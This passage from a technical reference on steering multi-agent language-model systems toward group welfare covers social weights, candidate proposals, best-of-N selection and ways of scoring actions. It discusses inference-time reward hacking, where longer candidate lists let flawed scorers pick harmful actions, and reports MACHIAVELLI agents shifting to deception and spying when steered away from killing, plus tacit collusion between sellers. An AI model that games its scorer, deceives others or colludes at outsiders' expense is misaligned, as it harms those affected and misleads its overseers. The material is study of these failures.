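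A designer could replace the average in SWA's formula with another measure, but would then have to derive the critical weight again. Using the minimum payoff would protect the worst-off agent but disregard the other agents' payoffs, so payoffs of 4, 4 and 4 would rank above payoffs of 3.9, 100 and 100.

The product is a compromise, since it rewards proportional gains. One more point doubles the product if it goes to an agent that has 1, but raises it by only 10% if it goes to an agent that has 10. The product works only when all payoffs are positive. A single zero makes it zero whatever the others receive, and two negative payoffs multiply to a positive number. Payoffs in the congestion game can be negative, so a designer would first have to add a constant to them, and the choice of constant can change which schedule the product favours. Adding 10 to every payoff in the table makes it favour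 the efficient schedule instead of the mixed one.

If the designer doesn't specify a measure and asks a language model what is best for the group, the answer depends on the model's own tendencies. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested these tendencies in 20 models. Each model assigned question-answering and mathematics tasks, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of differing ability. The researchers built 63 sequences of 50 tasks in which the same smaller models tended to do best throughout, so the model assigning the tasks could get more correct answers for the money by favouring them, or spread the work evenly at a lower return.

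The fairness measure is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the tasks received. The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and approaches 1 when one recipient gets everything. The efficiency measure is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. The overall score is the product of the two, so an allocator cannot score well by neglecting either. The table shows the models with the highest and lowest scores and three simple rules.

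| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (highest-scoring model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Choose among those with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Two of the simple rules scored higher than all 20 models, and random choice scored higher than 15 of them. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean towards total output at the expense of equality, and every model did distribute tasks less evenly than random choice. But the most efficient model reached an efficiency of only 69, little more than half that of the rule based on past returns. A strong preference for output should have produced more of it, so some of the inequality probably reflects poor choices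 of recipient. The researchers also found that several models that rank highly for general conversation relied more on the ability ratings they received at the start than on the results that followed, which supports this reading.

The allocations also changed with the prompt. In ten of the models, promising a reward for equal distribution or threatening a penalty for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The benchmark treats each task as a benefit to the model that receives it, as a stand-in for human work opportunities. Even so, a designer who wants a particular balance between output and equality has good reason to state it explicitly.

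### Who belongs to the group

The sum, the minimum and the product all leave out anyone who is not on the list of agents. A market with two sellers, based on a textbook model of competition and worked out for this reference, shows how much this can matter.

The sellers offer the same product and have no costs. They choose quantities q1 and q2, and the price is 1 − q1 − q2. Each seller maximises its own profit plus r times the other's, so the first seller maximises

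(q1 + r · q2) · (1 − q1 − q2)

If the first seller increases q1 slightly, it earns the price, 1 − q1 − q2, on each extra unit. The increase also lowers the price of everything already on sale, which costs the first seller q1 and the other seller q2 per extra unit. At the first seller's best quantity, the gain equals its own loss plus r times the other seller's loss, so 1 − q1 − q2 = q1 + r · q2. When both sellers choose the same quantity q, this becomes 1 − 2q = (1 + r)q, so q = 1/(3 + r).

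The buyers' surplus in the next table is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay.

| r | λ | Output of each seller | Price | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' surplus | Profit plus surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.245 | 0.163 | 0.408 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

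At r = 1, the two sellers together produce what a monopoly would. The weight raises their joint profit from 0.222 to 0.25, as intended, but buyers lose 0.097, more than three times the sellers' gain. Sellers that weigh each other's welfare this way are colluding in the economic sense, even if they never exchange a message.

The market has the same structure as an overloaded service. Milchtaich shows that competition in quantities is a special case of a congestion game with divisible demand. The shared resource is the buyers' willingness to pay, and each unit one seller offers makes that resource less valuable to the other. Cutting output corresponds to cutting requests to a busy server, and the formula for the blended objective is the same.

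The result reverses if the group includes the buyers. If each seller gives the buyers' surplus the same weight r as the other seller's profit, each produces 1/(3 − r), so output rises with r instead of falling. At r = 1 each seller produces 0.5, the price is zero, and the combined total reaches its maximum of 0.5. All of it goes to the buyers, so a seller's owner would be unlikely to choose that setting.

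Agents that share a rate limit or a computing budget do not necessarily harm outsiders by holding back, and sending fewer requests to a busy service may even help its other customers. But when agents set prices, choose how much to sell or bid against each other, they hold back at the expense of whoever is on the other side of the trade. A designer needs to know which situation the agents are in before raising the weight, and cannot work this out from λ and the agents' own payoffs.

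## Producing candidate actions and choosing among them

No social weight, however high, can make an agent choose a considerate action that is missing from its list of candidates.

### Where the candidates come from

When there are few legal actions, the software can list them all. An agent that picks one of two servers has two candidates, and one that may demand any whole number of units from 0 to 10 has eleven. Messages, code edits and search queries have too many possible versions to list, so the base model has to propose candidates.

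The simplest way is to run the model several times on the same prompt, with some randomness in its output, and collect the results. If each sample independently has probability p of being a considerate action, a list of k samples contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1, the chance of drawing at least one considerate option is 41% for five samples and 88% for twenty, and it takes 29 samples to reach 95%. With p = 0.01, it takes 299. It is less likely that every agent in a group has a considerate option. If five agents each draw five samples at p = 0.1, all five have one in about 1% of time steps, rising to 52% with twenty samples each.

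Gaps in the list can also shift the weight at which behaviour changes. In the congestion game at a severity of 1.6, the critical weight is 0.85. Suppose four agents demand 4 units each and the fifth has λ = 0.9, so its best demand is also 4. If its list contains only 3 and 10, its utility is 3.72 for demanding 3 and 3.76 for demanding 10. It therefore demands 10 and overloads the service by 6 units, even though its weight is above the critical one. By this calculation, made for this reference, λ would have to exceed 0.907 before the agent chose 3. The threshold shifts because the formula for λ* assumes that an agent can adjust its demand by any amount, which a short list doesn't allow.

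### Anchor actions

A designer can add fixed actions, which Mumcu and Yilmaz call "anchors", to the model's proposals. In the congestion game, an anchor could be an equal share of the capacity. For an agent whose request has just failed, it could be waiting a minute. A considerate action added as an anchor is always a candidate, even if the model would rarely propose it.

However, anchors reduce the base model's influence on the agent's actions. In SWA's experiment, a formula computes both scores, so the model contributes only its proposals. If the anchors were all the whole numbers from 0 to 10, the agent would behave almost identically whichever model it ran on. The steering would still work, but we would learn little about language models from the experiment.

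Mumcu and Yilmaz do not specify their anchors or the number of candidates. They attribute the differences between their five base models to random generation and limited candidate lists, which suggests that any anchors they used left gaps. They also do not report a run with anchors alone or a count of how often an anchor was chosen, either of which would show how much the models mattered.

### Better proposals instead of more

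A designer can also try to make the candidates more varied without adding more of them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* with agents that negotiate repeatedly with the same opponent. They used two games, one in which a buyer and a seller agree on a price and one in which two agents exchange resources that they value differently. At each turn, the agent considers five candidates. It simulates the rest of the negotiation after each one, with a language model playing the opponent, and picks the candidate with the highest simulated reward for itself.

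In one version, the model sampled the five candidates independently. In the other, it brainstormed five strategies, such as tit-for-tat or an even split, and then wrote an action for each. The table shows how much each version gained over the same model's ordinary play, averaged over ten runs.

| Base model | Candidates | Buyer | Seller | Exchange, moving first | Exchange, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
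| Claude Sonnet 4 | Independent | −1.16 | +2.78 | +28.00 | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Brainstormed | +3.02 | +2.80 | +30.65 | +1.92 |
| Qwen3 | Independent | +1.60 | +11.62 | +1.95 | +26.14 |
| Qwen3 | Brainstormed | +10.04 | +18.54 | +8.95 | +29.65 |
| Llama 3.3 | Independent | −1.78 | −1.28 | +5.95 | +7.92 |
| Llama 3.3 | Brainstormed | +4.80 | +14.74 | +13.27 | +6.08 |

Brainstorming did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, although several of the differences are smaller than the reported margins of error. Liu and colleagues also found that brainstormed messages varied more in meaning and in the prices they contained. This variety may not explain the whole gain, because brainstorming also makes the model reason about strategy before it writes, which could improve every candidate. Since these agents pursued only their own reward, the experiment doesn't show whether brainstorming produces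 more considerate options. A designer could directly prompt the model for at least one candidate meant to benefit the group.

A smaller experiment found no benefit from proposing candidates. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier study in which six parties negotiate over a sports complex. The prompt leads each agent through several reasoning steps, including proposing candidate deals. With GPT-4o mini, at least five parties accepted the final deal in 70% of runs, with or without that step. When the researchers also removed a step that reviewed earlier deals, the figure was 80%. The main comparison had ten runs per model, and with that many runs, a difference of 10 percentage points would be one negotiation.

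In that experiment the model wrote its candidates and chose among them in one response, with no separate scoring. There was also little room for improvement. In another test by García and colleagues, the lead negotiator found an acceptable deal in 90% of runs after one round of reasoning, without hearing from the other parties.

### Why more candidates can make the choice worse

SWA's selection step is a form of best-of-N sampling, a common way to improve a language model's output. The standard version draws N responses, scores each with a reward model (a model trained to predict how highly people would rate a response), and keeps the highest-scoring one. SWA replaces that score with the λ-weighted total.

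A longer list of candidates can lead to a worse choice only if some of the scores are wrong. When scores are imperfect, the highest-scoring candidate tends to be one that the scorer overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Overrating a candidate does no harm if it is still the best one, but serious mistakes about the highest-ranked actions can put a worse action first.

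A flaw in the scorer can outweigh the benefit of a longer list. Suppose 10% of a model's proposals are considerate, 89% are ordinary, and 1% are harmful but wrongly scored highest. The harmful proposals could be requests that don't count toward the shared limit but still slow everyone down. The agent makes a considerate choice only if its list includes a considerate action and no harmful one.

| Candidates | List has a considerate action | List has a misleading action | Agent chooses a considerate action |
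|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 39% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 72% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% | 60% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 37% |

The chance of a considerate choice peaks at 73%, with 23 candidates. With only five candidates, the bigger problem is that the list often lacks a considerate action. Adding one considerate anchor to the five samples helps more than drawing extra samples. It raises the chance of a considerate choice to 95%, because it supplies the missing action without adding another chance to draw a misleading one.

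The general theory has the same two opposing effects. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-N falls short of an ideal way of responding. With constants and logarithms left out and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound for k candidates is

C/k + ε · √k

Here ε is the scorer's typical error on the base model's responses, and C measures how rarely the model produces the ideal ones. If the ideal is a single action that the model proposes with probability p, C is 1/p. As the list gets longer, the first term shrinks because the list is more likely to include a good action, and the second grows because the list includes rarer responses, on which the scorer may be badly wrong.

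Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases no choice of k brings best-of-N's shortfall below roughly ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method can reach about ε. In those cases, making the scorer eight times as accurate would reduce best-of-N's shortfall only by a factor of four. This disadvantage largely disappears if the base model produces every ideal response reasonably often, which is another reason to improve the proposals.

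Consistent with the theory, Huang and colleagues found that best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, first rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly broad conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as candidates are added. It may rise or fall throughout, but if it rises and then starts to fall, adding more candidates will not raise it again.

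### Softer ways to choose

An agent doesn't have to take the candidate with the highest total. It can instead choose at random, with each candidate's probability proportional to

exp(s × score)

where s sets how sharply the choice favours high scores. At s = 0 every candidate on the list is equally likely, and as s grows the rule approaches taking the maximum. Khalaf and colleagues call this soft best-of-N. In one test they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and gave them scores that were correct except in the top 5%, where a higher score meant a worse response. From about 50 candidates upwards, the soft rule with the best value of s earned about 10% more true reward than taking the maximum. They also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one. Where a small model's scores consistently ran against the larger model's, the best setting was s = 0, which ignores the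 scores altogether.

Huang and colleagues propose a rule that penalises distance from the base model's distribution. The rule first draws a batch of responses and uses their scores to calculate a cut-off. It then draws new responses one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. The penalty limits how much more likely any response can become than it was under the base model, so an inflated score cannot make a rare response the usual choice. For any fixed penalty, the rule's performance guarantee holds however many candidates it draws.

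The next table compares the rules using the earlier example, where ordinary actions score 0.5, considerate ones 0.7 and misleading ones 1. The percentages were calculated for this reference, and the last four rows assume a very large number of samples.

| Selection rule | Considerate | Misleading | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, 23 candidates | 73% | 21% | 7% |
| Highest score, 100 candidates | 37% | 63% | 0% |
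| Exponentiated scores, s = 5 | 21% | 9% | 69% |
| Exponentiated scores, s = 10 | 24% | 48% | 29% |
| Distance penalty of 0.1 | 28% | 6% | 67% |
| Distance penalty of 0.025 | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The exponential rule does poorly here because it magnifies the gap between 0.7 and 1, and it would do better if the scorer overrated the harmful actions by less. The distance penalty does only slightly better than taking the maximum from a list of the right length. Its main benefit is that a longer list doesn't make the result worse. But the penalty also makes considerate actions less likely to be chosen if they are rare for the base model. At 0.1, the agent still does something ordinary two-thirds of the time. Anchors don't suit this approach well because they don't come from the base model, which might almost never propose them.

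Each of these rules has a setting to tune. Khalaf and colleagues provide a tuning procedure that needs a sample of responses with both their scores and their true rewards. For agents sharing a service, an operator could collect such a sample by recording the welfare that followed past decisions.

The best rule also depends on the measure of success. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge methods by win-rate, the share of pairwise comparisons that the chosen response wins, rather than by average reward. Best-of-N is still vulnerable to flaws in the scorer on this measure, but they prove that a simple variant removes this vulnerability and that some earlier alternatives are suboptimal. Win-rate suits reward models, which usually learn from pairwise comparisons. It is less suitable for group welfare because it treats a choice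 that loses the group one point the same as one that locks every agent out.

### Letting the objectives compete

All these rules start from one total per candidate. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the objectives separate for longer. Its method, CAGE, is based on common agency, a situation in economics where several parties, called principals, each offer incentives to the same agent. In CAGE, the principals are objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and the agent is a language model with fixed weights.

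CAGE works on tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. At each step it does the following:

1. Each objective has a score for each of the 50 likeliest next tokens, and the user gives each objective a weight.
2. Each principal chooses an incentive for every token, between zero and its weighted score. It gains when the model picks tokens it values, but has to pay the incentive on whatever token the model picks.
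3. The model responds by multiplying each token's original probability by exp(Y/τ), where Y is the total incentive on that token and τ sets how strongly the model keeps to its original distribution.
4. The algorithm recalculates each principal's best incentives given the others' until they stop changing.

The retry example shows how this differs from a weighted sum. Suppose the base model would retry 90% of the time and wait 10%, the social weight is 0.6, and τ is 0.1. Retrying is worth 0.36 and waiting 0.20 under the private objective, compared with 0.12 and 0.48 under the group objective. By a calculation made for this reference, the group objective's offer for waiting is about 0.19. The private objective's offer is zero, because the model already leans towards retrying and a further push would require an offer larger than the gain. These offers raise the chance of waiting from 10% to 42%.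 It would be 45% if the model responded in the same way to the weighted totals.

The competition therefore changes the result only slightly in this case, and the user still has to set the weights. A designer would also find it harder to predict a given weight's effect, because each principal's offer depends on the other principals' offers and on what the model would do anyway.

Chen and colleagues compare methods by hypervolume, which measures how large a range of trade-offs a method's results match or beat. On a test of helpfulness against harmlessness with Alpaca-7B, CAGE scored 261 and the best of three alternatives scored 114, an increase of 129%, although the paper describes it as more than 200%. With the larger Alpaca-65B, the scores were 356 and 262. On a test that added humour as a third objective, CAGE scored only slightly higher than the one alternative tested, 7.26 compared with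 7.17.

The large gain on the first test is hard to interpret because the same two reward models supplied the initial rewards and graded the final responses, so a method that exploited their errors would also have scored well. CAGE also needs the probability of each possible next token, which many paid services do not fully reveal, while SWA needs only the proposals.

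## Scoring each candidate for the agent and for the group

Every selection rule starts from scores, which can come from a formula, a language model acting as judge, a trained classifier, or a simulation of what would happen next. These sources differ in accuracy and in the scale of their numbers, and the scale can affect the choice of action as much as λ does.

Suppose an agent has two candidates, and the more selfish one has a private score that is higher by p and a group score that is lower by g. The agent switches to the more considerate one at

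λ = p / (p + g)

In the retry example, p is 0.4 and g is 0.6, so the switch comes at 0.4. Halving every group score would halve g and move the switch to 0.57. Adding 0.1 to every group score would leave the switch at 0.4, because only the differences between candidates matter.

### A formula for a known resource

If the designer knows the rules of the shared resource, software can calculate both scores without consulting a language model. Mumcu and Yilmaz do this in SWA's experiment. Their private score for demanding x units is x/x_max, where x_max is the most that one agent may demand. For the group score, the agent goes through these steps:

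1. Estimate the others' demand. The agent keeps an estimate μ of average demand per agent. After each time step it moves μ part of the way towards the average it has just observed, by a fraction α. This is an exponential moving average, in which older observations gradually lose influence.
2. Predict the load. The agent adds its own candidate demand to the estimate for the other agents, which gives x + (n − 1)μ.
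3. Predict welfare. It puts the predicted load X into the welfare formula of the congestion game, X − β · max(0, X − C).
4. Divide by a reference value. The paper suggests the capacity C. Welfare can never exceed C in this game, so the best possible score is then 1.
5. Clip. Any result below 0 becomes 0, and any result above 1 becomes 1.

The paper doesn't state values for x_max, α or the starting estimate, and it mentions C only as an example of a reference value. Mumcu and Yilmaz have also published example code, but the calculations below use only the paper. These calculations assume a limit of 10 units, as in the earlier examples, and a reference value of C.

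Suppose an agent's estimate was 4, the average demand in the last step was 6, and α is 0.5. The new estimate is 5, so the agent expects the other four agents to demand 20 units in total. The table compares two candidates at a severity of 1.6.

| Candidate demand | Private score | Predicted load | Predicted welfare | Group score | Total at λ = 0.7 | Total at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
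| 2 | 0.2 | 22 | 18.8 | 0.94 | 0.718 | 0.792 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 28 | 15.2 | 0.76 | 0.772 | 0.768 |

The agent demands 8 units at a weight of 0.7 and 2 units at 0.8. The formula takes little compute and is easy to check, but it needs correct values for C and β and a good estimate of the others' demand.

That estimate has a small flaw because the average in step 1 includes the agent's own demand. If four agents always demand 4 units and the fifth always demands 10, the average is 5.2. The fifth agent expects the others to use 20.8 units when they use only 16, so it concludes that the service has no room for it even though 4 units are free. An agent that can see total demand could avoid this by subtracting its own demand first.

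Mumcu and Yilmaz describe two optional adjustments to the group score but do not say whether their experiment used them. The first is a safety margin that starts the overload penalty slightly below the true capacity. The second subtracts γ · (X − C)² from predicted welfare, so the penalty grows faster the further the load is from capacity. With the second adjustment, the critical weight λ at which an agent stops gaining from extra demand varies with the load. With γ = 0.1 and a severity of 1.6, it is 0.77 when the load is just above capacity and 0.56 when the load is five units above.

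### The threshold that the scores produce

In the worked example, the agent holds back at λ = 0.8, although the theoretical critical weight at this severity is 0.85. The formulas for the scores explain the difference. Above capacity, one more unit raises the private score by 1/x_max and lowers the group score by (β − 1)/C. The two effects cancel at

λ = C / (C + (β − 1) · x_max)

An agent using SWA's scores would follow this threshold as long as clipping has no effect. The formula includes x_max, which the theoretical formula does not, and omits the number of agents. The table, calculated for this reference, compares the two formulas for five agents and a capacity of 20.

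| Scores | Threshold, β = 1.6 | Threshold, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory: payoff R_i and average welfare W/n | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Own demand x and average welfare W/n | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| x/x_max and W/C, with x_max = 5.88 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| x/x_max and W/C, with x_max = 8 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| x/x_max and W/C, with x_max = 10 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| x/x_max and W/C, with x_max = 20 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

The experiment's scores differ from the theory's in two ways that have opposite effects on the threshold. First, the private score leaves out the agent's own share of the loss from overload, which makes restraint less attractive and raises the threshold, as the second row shows. Second, dividing by x_max and C gives the group more influence, which lowers the threshold. With x_max = 10, a point of welfare adds 1/20 to the group score and a unit of demand adds 1/10 to the private score, a ratio of one to two. In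 the theory the ratio is one to five, so the implemented scores give the group two and a half times as much influence at the same λ.

The two thresholds agree only if x_max equals C/(n − β), which is 5.88 at a severity of 1.6 and 10 at a severity of 3, so no single limit on demand reproduces both theoretical values. SWA's experiment varied λ in steps of 0.1, so at the lower severity only the runs at λ = 0.8 could distinguish a switch at 0.77 from one at 0.85.

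The missing n matters more in larger groups. With fifty agents and a severity of 1.6, the theoretical weight is 0.988. The implemented threshold stays at 0.77 if capacity stays at 20 and rises to 0.97 if capacity also increases to 200. In both cases, an operator who set λ from the theoretical formula would set it higher than necessary, which favors restraint. But with a limit of 4.5 units and five agents, the implemented threshold is 0.88, so λ = 0.86 would pass the theoretical test but leave every agent with a reason to overload the service.

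A designer can remove the discrepancy by scoring the quantities that appear in the theory. The private score would be the agent's predicted payoff, including its share of the loss, and the group score would be predicted welfare divided by n. Dividing both scores by the same number, such as x_max, keeps them small without changing the threshold.

### What clipping removes

Clipping keeps one extreme estimate from dominating the total, but it also removes differences between bad outcomes. At a severity of 3, predicted welfare falls to zero at a load of 30, so every higher load gets a group score of 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer 31 units to 50.

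The next table, calculated for this reference, shows how clipping affects an agent that may demand 0 to 10 units. Without clipping, the agent would switch from demanding 10 units to demanding none at λ = 0.5 in every row.

| Expected demand of the other four agents | λ at which the agent switches, β = 3 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.63 |
| 28 | 0.83 |
| 30 or more | No switch below 1 |

The group score distinguishes least between candidates when overload is most severe. If each agent initially expects the others to demand 10 units each, all its candidates get a group score of 0, and it demands 10 itself at any λ below 1. All five agents then demand 10, which confirms their expectation. Mumcu and Yilmaz report that overload disappeared at this severity once λ reached 0.5, so their agents presumably started with a lower estimate of the others' demand.

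At a severity of 1.6, welfare stays positive up to a load of 53. Five agents with a limit of 10 cannot reach that load, so clipping has no effect at this severity. A designer could also leave out the lower limit on scores, since negative scores do not interfere with choosing the highest total.

### Asking a language model

Many shared resources have no such formula. For example, nobody can calculate exactly how much a long message in a shared conversation will hamper the other agents. Mumcu and Yilmaz suggest that in these cases a language model score each candidate using a rubric that covers how the action affects every other agent's chances of success and which shared resources it uses. They did not test this in their experiment.

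A judge of this kind needs to know what the other agents want and how strongly an action would affect them. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence about this ability. Two copies of a language model negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, such as price, delivery date and warranty, and each side had its own randomly drawn priorities. In some runs, the prompt gave one or both sides a ranked summary of what the other wanted. The main experiment used Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations per condition.

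The researchers checked the models' written reasoning for statements about the other side. A statement was correct if it named one of the other side's five most important features and the direction that side preferred. Among buyers given the summary, accuracy passed 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation. Sellers improved more slowly. Models without the summary were less accurate but still did better than chance, so they could infer some preferences from the conversation alone.

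This knowledge did not reliably help the side that had it. In the table, 0 means a side did no better than its walk-away point, and 1 means it got its ideal deal.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Sum | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
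| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Sellers who knew what buyers wanted tended to give it to them without getting enough in return. The sum rose in every condition with more information, which looks encouraging for a group score, but one of these gains may depend on leaving out failed negotiations. If the averages cover only completed deals, as they do in the study's other experiment, counting each failure as zero makes the sum fall from 0.95 to 0.87 when only the seller has the information.

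For SWA, the results suggest that a model can often tell which direction another agent would prefer, especially when given the agent's priorities. A weighted rule also combines the two scores for the model, so the model doesn't have to perform the step at which the negotiators failed. However, the accuracy test did not cover how much each side would gain or lose, and welfare is a sum of those amounts. Cosentino and colleagues also found that the final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price. A judge might similarly give too much weight to any number in its prompt.

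The sellers' behaviour also suggests that a model might favour the other side even when it rates how well an action serves its own task. The private score would then include some concern for others before the rule adds the group score, making the agent more accommodating than λ implies.

Even an accurate judge loses information if its scale is coarse. If a judge in the congestion game rates group effects in steps of 0.1, the group scores of 0.94 and 0.76 in the worked example become 0.9 and 0.8. The gap shrinks from 0.18 to 0.1, and the switch moves from 0.77 to 0.86. Two candidates that differ by only one unit, with group scores of 0.94 and 0.91, would get the same rating, so the judge would give the agent no reason to prefer the smaller demand.

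### Training a classifier

A classifier is a smaller model that learns from labelled examples to recognise one property, such as whether an action deceives somebody. It takes less compute to run than a large judge, and its developers can measure its errors before anyone uses it. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used classifiers to steer agents on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games with actions labelled for harm, deception, power-seeking and similar properties.

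The study steered reinforcement-learning agents, each trained on one game to collect as many points as possible, rather than the language-model agents that SWA is meant for. For comparison, it also included agents built on LLaMA 2 7B, a language model from 2023, but it only prompted these agents and did not apply the classifiers to them.

The method mixes two sets of probabilities at each choice. One comes from the trained agent, which gives higher probability to actions that it expects to earn more points. The other comes from the classifier, which gives higher probability to actions that seem less likely to have the unwanted property. With a mixing weight m, the probability of each action is

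(1 − m) · agent's probability + m · classifier's probability

The expression has the same form as SWA's total but a different effect. Drawing an action from the mixture is equivalent to tossing a weighted coin to decide whether to follow the agent or the classifier. At m = 0.5, the agent's original policy still determines half the choices, so a classifier that is certain an action is harmful can at most halve that action's probability. SWA chooses the action with the highest total, so it can rule out such an action entirely.

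The tests used ten games. The table gives points as a percentage of the maximum and scales the harm measures so that an agent acting at random scores 100. "Disutility" counts actions that reduce other characters' well-being, so it is the measure closest to a group score.

| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 177 |
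| Same agent, m = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 | 102 |
| Same agent, m = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 | 96 |
| Trained with a penalty for harmful actions | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| LLaMA 2 with an ethical prompt | 12.4 | 97 | 99 | 101 |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chooses by the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 89 | 66 |

At a mixing weight of 0.5, the classifiers reduced violations by 62 points on this scale, but the agent also lost almost half its score in the games. The agent trained with a penalty reduced violations nearly as much and lost only two percentage points of its score. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms training-time alignment in ethical behaviour, which is true of the harm measures but leaves out the much larger loss in game score. Their method has the advantage that an operator can change the weight without retraining the agent.

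Violations of the property that a classifier targeted fell further than violations overall. The figure for killing, for example, dropped from 162 to 101 at m = 0.5 and to 50 at m = 1. But agents steered away from killing and physical harm tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative. A group score that covers only one kind of harm could similarly push agents towards another.

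The classifiers had an average accuracy of 89% and detected about 90% of the actions that had the relevant property. However, some of the properties are very rare. For killing and trespassing, the data contain about 100 positive examples and nearly 20,000 negative ones. By this report's own calculation, a classifier with the average figures would correctly flag 90 of the positive examples and wrongly flag about 2,200 of the negative ones.

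False alarms do less damage when the rule only compares the actions available at one moment, since a truly harmful action may still look worse than the rest. Even so, with full control, the classifier brought disutility only 4% below random play, compared with 34% for an agent that used the true labels. Some of this gap may come from the conversion to probabilities, which leaves flagged actions some chance of being selected.

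### Simulating what happens next

None of the scores so far takes account of how others will respond to an action. An agent can estimate this by simulating the next several steps, as the negotiating agents of Liu and colleagues do. Jing, Li and colleagues, in *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning*, built an agent of this kind for Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen and have to prepare and serve dishes together. For every legal action, their DTPAgent does the following:

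1. One language model predicts what the partner will do, using examples of the partner's earlier behaviour.
2. Another predicts the resulting state of the kitchen and the reward, again from earlier examples.
3. The agent picks its own next move at random, and the simulation repeats these steps until the end of the game.
4. After ten such runs, the action's score is the highest total reward that any of them reached.

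The agent then takes the action with the highest score. Neither language model is trained for the game, and both improve only as the list of examples grows.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, DTPAgent predicted its partner's next action correctly in 50% to 62% of cases, depending on the kitchen layout, compared with about 17% for random guesses. If errors were independent, it would predict five steps in a row correctly less than a tenth of the time. DTPAgent still generally did better than both specially trained agents and other language-model agents when it played with unfamiliar partners, so the simulations evidently don't have to be exact to rank the actions usefully. Performance dropped markedly when the researchers replaced either prediction model with random guesses, and tended to rise with the number of simulated runs. Four other base models of similar size gave broadly comparable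 results, although the average score in one position of the hardest layout ranged from 44 to 62.

Overcooked gives both players the same reward, so DTPAgent has no private score to weigh against a group score. Jing and colleagues leave games with conflicting interests, and those with more than two agents, to future research. In principle the extension is simple, because a simulation that predicts each agent's payoff supplies both scores from one run and in the same units. This would avoid the shifting thresholds described above. It could also help with the bad equilibria that arise when an altruistic agent assumes nobody will react to its move.

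However, taking the best of ten runs would be risky for a shared service. The rule makes some sense in Overcooked, where the agent's simulated moves are random and the average run would understate what it could achieve. But the best run is also the one where the others happened to behave most conveniently. If the others hold back in 20% of simulations, there is an 89% chance that they will hold back in at least one of ten, and a greedy demand will look harmless. Averaging the runs would give a more realistic group score.

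Simulation also takes a lot of computation. With six possible actions, ten runs for each and 20 simulated steps, a single decision takes 2,400 model calls. Jing and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping unpromising simulations early.

### Putting the scores on one scale

If a designer takes the private score from one source, such as a classifier, and the group score from another, such as a judge, 0.1 on one scale may not be comparable to 0.1 on the other. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) faced a version of this problem in *Steering Frozen LLMs*, with a system that chooses among 90 sets of standing instructions for a small language model. One model scores each answer's usefulness and another estimates the probability that it is safe. The system multiplies usefulness by w and safety by 1 − w.

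The average total could fall as w, the weight on usefulness, rose, even if the system chose comparable instructions. Safety scores were mostly close to 1 and usefulness scores were lower on average, so shifting weight from safety to usefulness lowered the total. For example, an answer with a safety score of 0.95 and a usefulness score of 0.5 has a total of 0.95 at w = 0 and 0.5 at w = 1. Designers can plot each score separately against w to avoid mistaking this decline for a change in behaviour.

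Unlike a difference in averages, a difference in spread between the agent and group scores affects which candidate wins, because it changes p or g in the formula for two candidates. If almost every candidate gets a group score between 0.95 and 1, even a high social weight may have little influence.

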